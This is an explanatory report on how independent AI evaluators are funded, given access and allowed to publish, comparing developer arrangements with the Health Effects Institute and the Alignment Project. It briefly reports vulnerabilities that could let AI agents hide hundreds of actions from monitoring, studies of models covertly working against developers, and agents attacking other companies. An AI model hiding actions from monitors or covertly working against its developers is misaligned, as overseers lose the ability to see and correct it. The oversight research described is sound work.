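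*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites Reuel and colleagues (2025) for reports that developers limit what evaluators can learn about a model's effects on society, and for the finding that people from poorer parts of the world are consistently underrepresented in evaluations of social impact. These gaps don't prove that developers steer evaluators away from social harms, because such harms are hard to measure and many evaluators set up their organisations specifically to study catastrophic risks.

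Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, data, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the study's definition, which counts evaluators as independent only if they can continue their work without a supplier's approval. Still, freedom to choose methods doesn't prevent a supplier from ending a project by withdrawing access.

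AEF-1, which Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for evaluations. In Adan and colleagues' summary, evaluators need at least open-ended access to the model, and ideally to its internals. They also need enough time and computing power to explore unexpected results, and control over their scope, methods and the presentation of their findings. Evaluators who adopt the standard answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Disclosure doesn't give them more time, but it lets readers know when time was short, as when SecureBio had four days instead of 20.

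### Payment and business ties

METR states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but it depends on developers for access. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR wrote in one report that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and that some people involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

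Anthropic's first embedded evaluator has closer commercial ties to the company. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. They had already announced a partnership in December 2025 to run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay directly for Accenture's evaluation work.

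A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developer they assess. NPR found that neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release, and Anthropic did not respond to its request for comment. Accenture has experience with how businesses use AI and is unlikely to depend on one customer. But a finding that drove away Anthropic's business customers could also hurt Accenture's joint venture with the company.

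Evaluators with no ties to developers are hard to find. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on both nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that experts have probably crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. A fund could at least separate payment from the developer's choice of evaluator, but evaluators would still need the developer to give them access.

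### The pledges and the talks over publication

On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day, and OpenAI later said that assessors should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that called for independent evaluation but didn't specify how the reviews should work.

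In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish and were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff could take information to rivals. They had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to one of Reuters' sources.

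Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators already known to it controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether the redactions were major.

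These replies do not rule out the problem that Reuters' sources described. A developer that cannot reject a report can still weaken it by removing the evidence, and information about how a model works is often both a trade secret and relevant to its risks. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the evaluators' letter, which called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

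### Three dismissals at OpenAI

During the talks, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said on 1 October that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (AFP, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). AFP reported that the alleged violations included work involving an outside evaluator.

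Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the company told him orally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, as reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He added that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

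OpenAI denied that it had fired anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three fired researchers had described in a public letter. They gave no details because the company generally keeps employment matters private. The three had posted their letter on 8 October. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports their claim that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

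Neither side has published enough evidence to show which explanation is right. An employer can have a good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and an employee may not know everything an investigation found. But the dismissals could make embedded evaluation harder even if OpenAI's account is correct. Evaluators need employees to tell them what isn't in the documents, and employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may say as little as possible.

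Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI didn't end the relationship, and in November it signed agreements with evaluators including METR.

### What the companies have agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Reuters reported in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

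On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it. The table compares Apollo's terms at OpenAI with METR's at Anthropic. It draws on Reuters' account, Apollo's statement as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and a summary in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

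| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrowly defined redactions | Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential evidence for them |
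| Response to redactions | METR can publicly question them | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. It can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo would have to find that in the records or get OpenAI to confirm it before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of rumors, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that its records don't contain.

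Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Korbak called Altman's September promise an overpromise that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The evaluators' terms do seem narrower than an employee's, because colleagues could answer an employee's questions without needing approval.

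The November agreements also set much of the research agenda. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR can set its own priorities within its alignment assessment, but only for OpenAI's largest training run. None of the four projects is about harm to ordinary users, such as emotional dependence. Starting with alignment and monitoring was reasonable after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies, and Charnock and colleagues also recommend it.

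Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The third tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights afterwards.

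A trial period is a sensible way to build trust with an organisation that will handle secrets. But it also gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic will see what SecureBio writes about Anthropic before deciding whether to promote it. Michael Wagner described academics in the Meta election studies as having "independence by permission", and that description fits SecureBio too.

### The case for confidentiality

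Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict what evaluators see and publish. Anthropic argues that some information about its safety work could help malicious people, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. A full description of how an agent could avoid monitoring would help an attacker until the developer fixed the weakness. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work on site may come across secrets unrelated to their task, and that helping them takes up employees' time. They suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what evaluators can take away and requiring a waiting period before evaluators work for a rival.

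Invited evaluators have also published findings that developers might have preferred to keep private. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood found more vulnerabilities at OpenAI during a separate pilot review between 21 July and 11 August, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*). OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

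These examples show that evaluators invited by a company can still report unfavourable findings, but not how many such findings remain unpublished. A company may also find flaws in its monitoring relatively easy to accept, because it can fix them and announce that its systems are now safer. A recommendation to delay a profitable model would cost it much more to follow.

In the OpenAI pilot, the company received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to this and had let OpenAI redact sensitive information, with no right to disclose the redactions. Outsiders cannot compare the two documents, which would directly measure how much the publication terms changed what readers learned. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

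Charnock and colleagues propose a compromise in which evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and developers can redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. Evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions and take serious unresolved problems to the developer's board. This would protect most secrets, but evaluators would still depend on developers to let them in unless a law required access.

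### What Illinois and California require

Illinois has gone further than California in requiring evaluations. Its law, SB 315, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. From 2028, they must also hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with the law. Because each developer writes its own framework and hires its own auditor, it may keep considerable influence over who conducts the audit and what it covers.

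California's SB 813, which legislators passed in September 2026, creates a designation for independent verification organisations. To earn it, an organisation must show a state agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations that want to do this verification need the designation by 2028, but the law doesn't require any developer to hire one. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

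Illinois requires an audit, and California sets qualifications for evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, that would combine the two approaches. Organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess large developers every six months to verify that they are reducing catastrophic risks. Licensing would make it harder for a developer to hire an unqualified evaluator, but the required assessments would cover only catastrophic risks, not the everyday harms that worry Kalkar and colleagues.

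## The Health Effects Institute and the Alignment Project: company money, questions chosen by others

AI developers influence outside evaluations because they decide who gets access and often fund the work. American car makers were once in a similar position with research on exhaust fumes. In 1977 the Clean Air Act made them responsible for testing the health effects of their vehicles' emissions. The Health Effects Institute's *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions* recalls that poor relations between the industry and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) led to "dueling, defensive science". In 1980 the agency's head and the companies' chief executives launched the institute, a non-profit that takes money from both sides and commissions the research itself.

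### How the institute chooses its research

The EPA and the world's vehicle makers typically provide balanced shares of the Health Effects Institute's core funding, according to its *HEI Sponsors*. Their interests often conflict, since a regulator defending a strict limit may welcome evidence of harm that a manufacturer may hope not to see. Each therefore has a reason to object if the other gains control.

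The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) describes how the institute chooses its studies. Sponsors, other public agencies, campaign groups and academics propose questions. A research committee of scientists with no ties to the sponsors decides which to pursue and writes a call for applications. Outside experts score the applications, the committee recommends the best, and the board of directors approves them. Sponsors can comment on a draft of the call but have no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing the studies. They do approve the board's members, who can't be affiliated with them.

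Suppose a manufacturer wants a study of fumes from a new engine and suggests testing healthy young adults. The committee could accept the topic but ask researchers to test people with asthma, who are more likely to react. The company would have influenced the question without controlling the design.

A second committee, independent of the first, reviews each finished study and publishes a critique with it. Outside auditors check some studies midway, including those likely to affect regulation. The institute publishes all results, and the underlying data where confidentiality allows, so a sponsor can't suppress a study it dislikes.

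Sponsors still have some say over the research agenda. The institute writes a new plan every five years with extensive advice from them, and they use the plan to decide whether to renew their funding. The institute acknowledges that it has broadened its scope partly in response to sponsors' concerns. Balanced funding also does little to get a question studied when both the EPA and the manufacturers would rather avoid it.

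The institute has published findings that vehicle makers might not have chosen to pay for. In 2022 its experts finished a review of more than 350 studies and concluded that traffic pollution remained an important public health concern. Another project found that replacing old diesel school buses improved attendance, though that result also gives schools a reason to buy new buses. The EPA's latest assessments of four major types of pollutant cite 38 of the institute's reports. The citations show that the regulator finds the work useful, but they don't show that the funding has no effect.

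### Rechecking the Six Cities study

The institute's best-known project began with a dispute over other people's research. Harvard researchers had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that the death rate, adjusted for smoking and other differences, was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In 1995 a study of about 550,000 volunteers recruited by the American Cancer Society found that the death rate was 17 per cent higher in the areas with the most fine-particle pollution than in those with the least. The EPA relied heavily on both studies when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997.

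Industry groups contested the findings and, with allies in Congress, demanded the raw data. Harvard refused to make the records public because it had promised the participants confidentiality. It agreed instead to let the Health Effects Institute arrange an independent reanalysis, and the institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa.

Krewski's team first checked samples of the data against the original records and tried to reproduce the published results. It then tested whether the link between pollution and death held when it used other statistical methods and accounted for other factors, such as income, climate and other pollutants. In 2000 the team reported differences of 28 and 18 per cent, almost the same as the original 26 and 17.

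The further tests qualified the findings but did not overturn them. The link was weaker among people with more education. In the Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths, which made it harder to blame fine particles alone. A reanalysis also can't fix a study's design. If people in dirtier cities differed in some way that nobody had recorded, Krewski's team could not have adjusted for it either.

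The reanalysis strengthened the case for the EPA's limits, but it didn't end the dispute. In 2013 the House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data from the same two studies. Critics of the limits could also point out that the EPA, which had a stake in the answer, paid a large part of the institute's budget, and people worried about industry influence can make the same objection about the car makers. Joint funding makes control by one side less likely, but critics of either side still have a sponsor to distrust. Doubts about the institute's credibility date back to its early work. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report Congress requested from its auditors at the GAO, examined the institute's structure, its controls and the quality of its research.

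### Who sets the Alignment Project's topics

The Alignment Project is a newer attempt to put company money into research that someone else selects. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched it in July 2025 to fund alignment research. By February 2026 it had more than £27 million, including £5.6 million, about a fifth, from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it, along with the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes and several philanthropic funders.

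The UK AI Security Institute sets the topics for the Alignment Project. *Our priority research areas* covers two problems: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Researchers can propose other approaches to these problems, and the institute refers them to lists of ideas from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

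The agenda is more detailed on subjects that the UK AI Security Institute's staff and collaborators already study. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* mentions scalable oversight, which OpenAI also listed as a topic for its own grants in 2023. Nothing indicates that OpenAI asked for the topic to be included. The institute has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they may have brought their interests with them.

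The expert advisory board that guides the fund's research focus includes Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The Health Effects Institute would not allow a sponsor's director to sit on the committees that set its priorities. The fund's advisers may have much less power than those committees, but people with ties to AI developers are still closer to the choice of topics than the phrase "independent research" suggests.

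### Who reviews the proposals and what the money covers

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round attracted more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101, and the fund made 60 awards.

Staff researchers at the UK AI Security Institute judged the initial proposals, then helped the shortlisted applicants improve theirs. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), these staff could not sit on the final assessment panel, because they might favour the applicants they had helped. A separate selection board decided which proposals to fund. Excluding the staff from the panel was sensible, but the independent panel saw only about one proposal in eight. If the staff preferred familiar methods, they could reject an unusual idea before the panel saw it.

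OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant does not influence the selection process and pays for more projects that have already passed review. This protects the first round well if OpenAI joined too late to affect the review, but the fund's rules would have allowed the company more influence. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says that each funder may score applications by its own criteria and that funders other than the British government may set different terms for their grants. Anthropic had backed the fund from the start, so it could in principle have used these rules. The guidance does not say which funders would use them.

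The selection criteria also leave room for companies' interests. Reviewers considered whether a project was relevant, feasible, original and likely to produce something useful, and whether its team could deliver it. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* told applicants to judge usefulness partly by how their research fitted the needs of industry or regulators. A project that helps a developer build a safer model easily meets this test, while one that concludes the developer shouldn't build the model at all might meet it only by being useful to regulators.

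Most awards range from £50,000 to £1 million. They can cover salaries, materials, software licences, travel and some overheads, but not lobbying. Recipients may also get cloud computing and advice from the institute's researchers. Universities and non-profits receive grants, while companies may receive investment in exchange for shares. Researchers own what they produce, but the Alignment Project gets a free licence to use it and can pass that licence on.

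The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could control AI, and physicists at Stanford who want to make training more predictable. Another award went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is one of the fund's advisers. This is an obvious conflict of interest. However, the fund says it considers conflicts during assessment, and nothing suggests that Bengio helped choose the project.

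The portfolio is broader than the developers' own grant programmes, but it shares their main limit. The fund is for risks from misaligned AI, so a study of how chatbots affect lonely teenagers would probably have to present the harm as a failure of alignment. That may be possible, since the institute accepts proposals on sycophancy.

In explaining its grant, OpenAI says that developers are well placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, and recommends theoretical and exploratory work for outsiders. This division of labour may be efficient, but it leaves the company in charge of the experiments most likely to reveal a problem in its own models, because a grant for cloud computing doesn't let outsiders examine a closed model.

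### How the two arrangements compare

| | Health Effects Institute | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | The EPA and vehicle makers, usually in balance | Governments, AI and cloud companies, philanthropists and investors |
| Who sets the topics | Committees with no ties to sponsors, after taking sponsors' advice | The UK AI Security Institute, with advisers who include a developer's employee |
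| Funders' role in selection | None | Each may score applications by its own criteria |
| Review of finished work | A separate committee publishes a critique | The project team checks whether researchers achieved the agreed outcomes |
| Publication | All results, and data where possible | Any restrictions decided case by case |
| Continuity | Sponsors renew funding every five years | No similar programme likely in 2026 |

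The Health Effects Institute and the Alignment Project both put an intermediary between the company and the researcher, and both mix company and public money. The institute has stronger rules for what happens after the award. An Alignment Project grantee with an unwelcome result can try to publish it in a journal, but the fund does not promise to publish every result itself. The institute's rules suit its purpose because regulators need to rely on individual studies when they set limits. The Alignment Project funds earlier, more speculative work, for which a full audit would often be a waste of money.

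The Alignment Project may depend less on any one company, because OpenAI's share is only about a fifth. But it has no equivalent of the five-year renewal. In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that a second round would open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later stated, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who needs five years to study a problem can't rely on a fund that may not reopen, whereas a developer's own safety team can plan that far ahead.

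Either institution could also lose its funding. If the car makers left, the Health Effects Institute would lose a large part of its core budget, and its staff know this when they write the next plan. A government that dislikes air-pollution rules could withdraw the EPA's share too.

### What researchers know about remedies

Few studies have tested whether arrangements like these reduce bias. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (2025), a review in the journal *Research Integrity and Peer Review*, looked for evidence on ways to reduce such bias in drug and medical-device research. It screened 6,385 articles published between 2009 and August 2023 and found 81 relevant studies, most of which dealt only with rules that require researchers to disclose their financial ties.

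Even these studies mostly covered whether the rules existed and whether people followed them. Thirty-four surveyed policies, and only 16 examined a policy's effects. The reviewers concluded that disclosure was "not particularly effective" at reducing bias or its consequences. They called for research on other remedies and on the conditions that create conflicts of interest.

One reason is that disclosure rules have many gaps. In the median survey, 97 per cent of journals had a policy for authors, but only 32 per cent had one for editors. Researchers compared authors' statements with outside records, such as the payments that American law requires drug and device companies to report. The share that matched completely ranged from 1 to 94 per cent across studies. High figures can be misleading, because an author who has no ties and declares none counts as a match. Among doctors who had received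 at least $1 million from one maker of orthopaedic devices and then published in the field, only 15 per cent consistently named the company.

Better enforcement would fix the false statements, but some bias would remain even if everyone told the truth. A reader who learns that a company paid for a drug trial knows to be careful, but doesn't know whether to cut the reported benefit by a tenth or by half.

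The review can't show that the other remedies work better, because it covered only English-language research on conflict-of-interest policies for drugs and devices. It would have missed much of the evidence on trial registration and on institutions such as the Health Effects Institute. The case for having someone other than the funder choose the research question rests mainly on how funding bias arises, and there is little direct evidence that this reduces the bias.

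### Paying AI evaluators from a common fund

AI evaluation has a similar problem because developers usually choose their evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another.

A developer that chooses its evaluators and which reports to publish can mislead readers even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of five qualified evaluators independently has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. A developer that must accept whichever evaluator it is assigned has a 20 per cent chance of a clean report. If it can hire all five and publish only the best report, its chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

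Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund to prevent this. A law would require AI companies to pay a fee in advance, based on how many models they had, how often they changed them and how hard the models were to assess. A separate administrator would collect the money, and a public body would approve its budget. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the fund.

When a system needed an evaluation, qualified evaluators would submit plans for testing it. A committee whose members served fixed terms would first reject technically inadequate plans, then compare the costs of the rest. If several plans were suitable, the committee could rotate the work among the evaluators who submitted them. The company could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but it could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work, whatever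 the result, and evaluators would not earn more by finding more faults. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

Parts of this scheme have precedents. American law makes public companies pay for the body that oversees their auditors, but the companies still choose the auditors. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can itself appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts, through a trust that initially received $130 million. The trust holds the members' contracts, so Meta can't simply dismiss them, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

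Evaluators would still need access, so Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make companies share the necessary information. They also want it to let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not pass an evaluation by withholding documents. They suggest that an arbitrator with binding authority settle disputes over trade secrets.

Assigning evaluators also helps less if most of them share developers' views about which risks matter. A committee could rotate the work fairly among five organisations that all specialise in catastrophic risks, and nobody would test whether a tutoring program misleads children. Kalkar and colleagues would leave lawmakers, rather than companies, to decide which uses need evaluation, which would make the choice of question political.

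Companies could not stop paying a compulsory fee, which is the scheme's main advantage over the Health Effects Institute and the Alignment Project, but they could still lobby to reduce it. Drug makers have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews of their products since 1992, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years, after the agency negotiates the terms with the industry.
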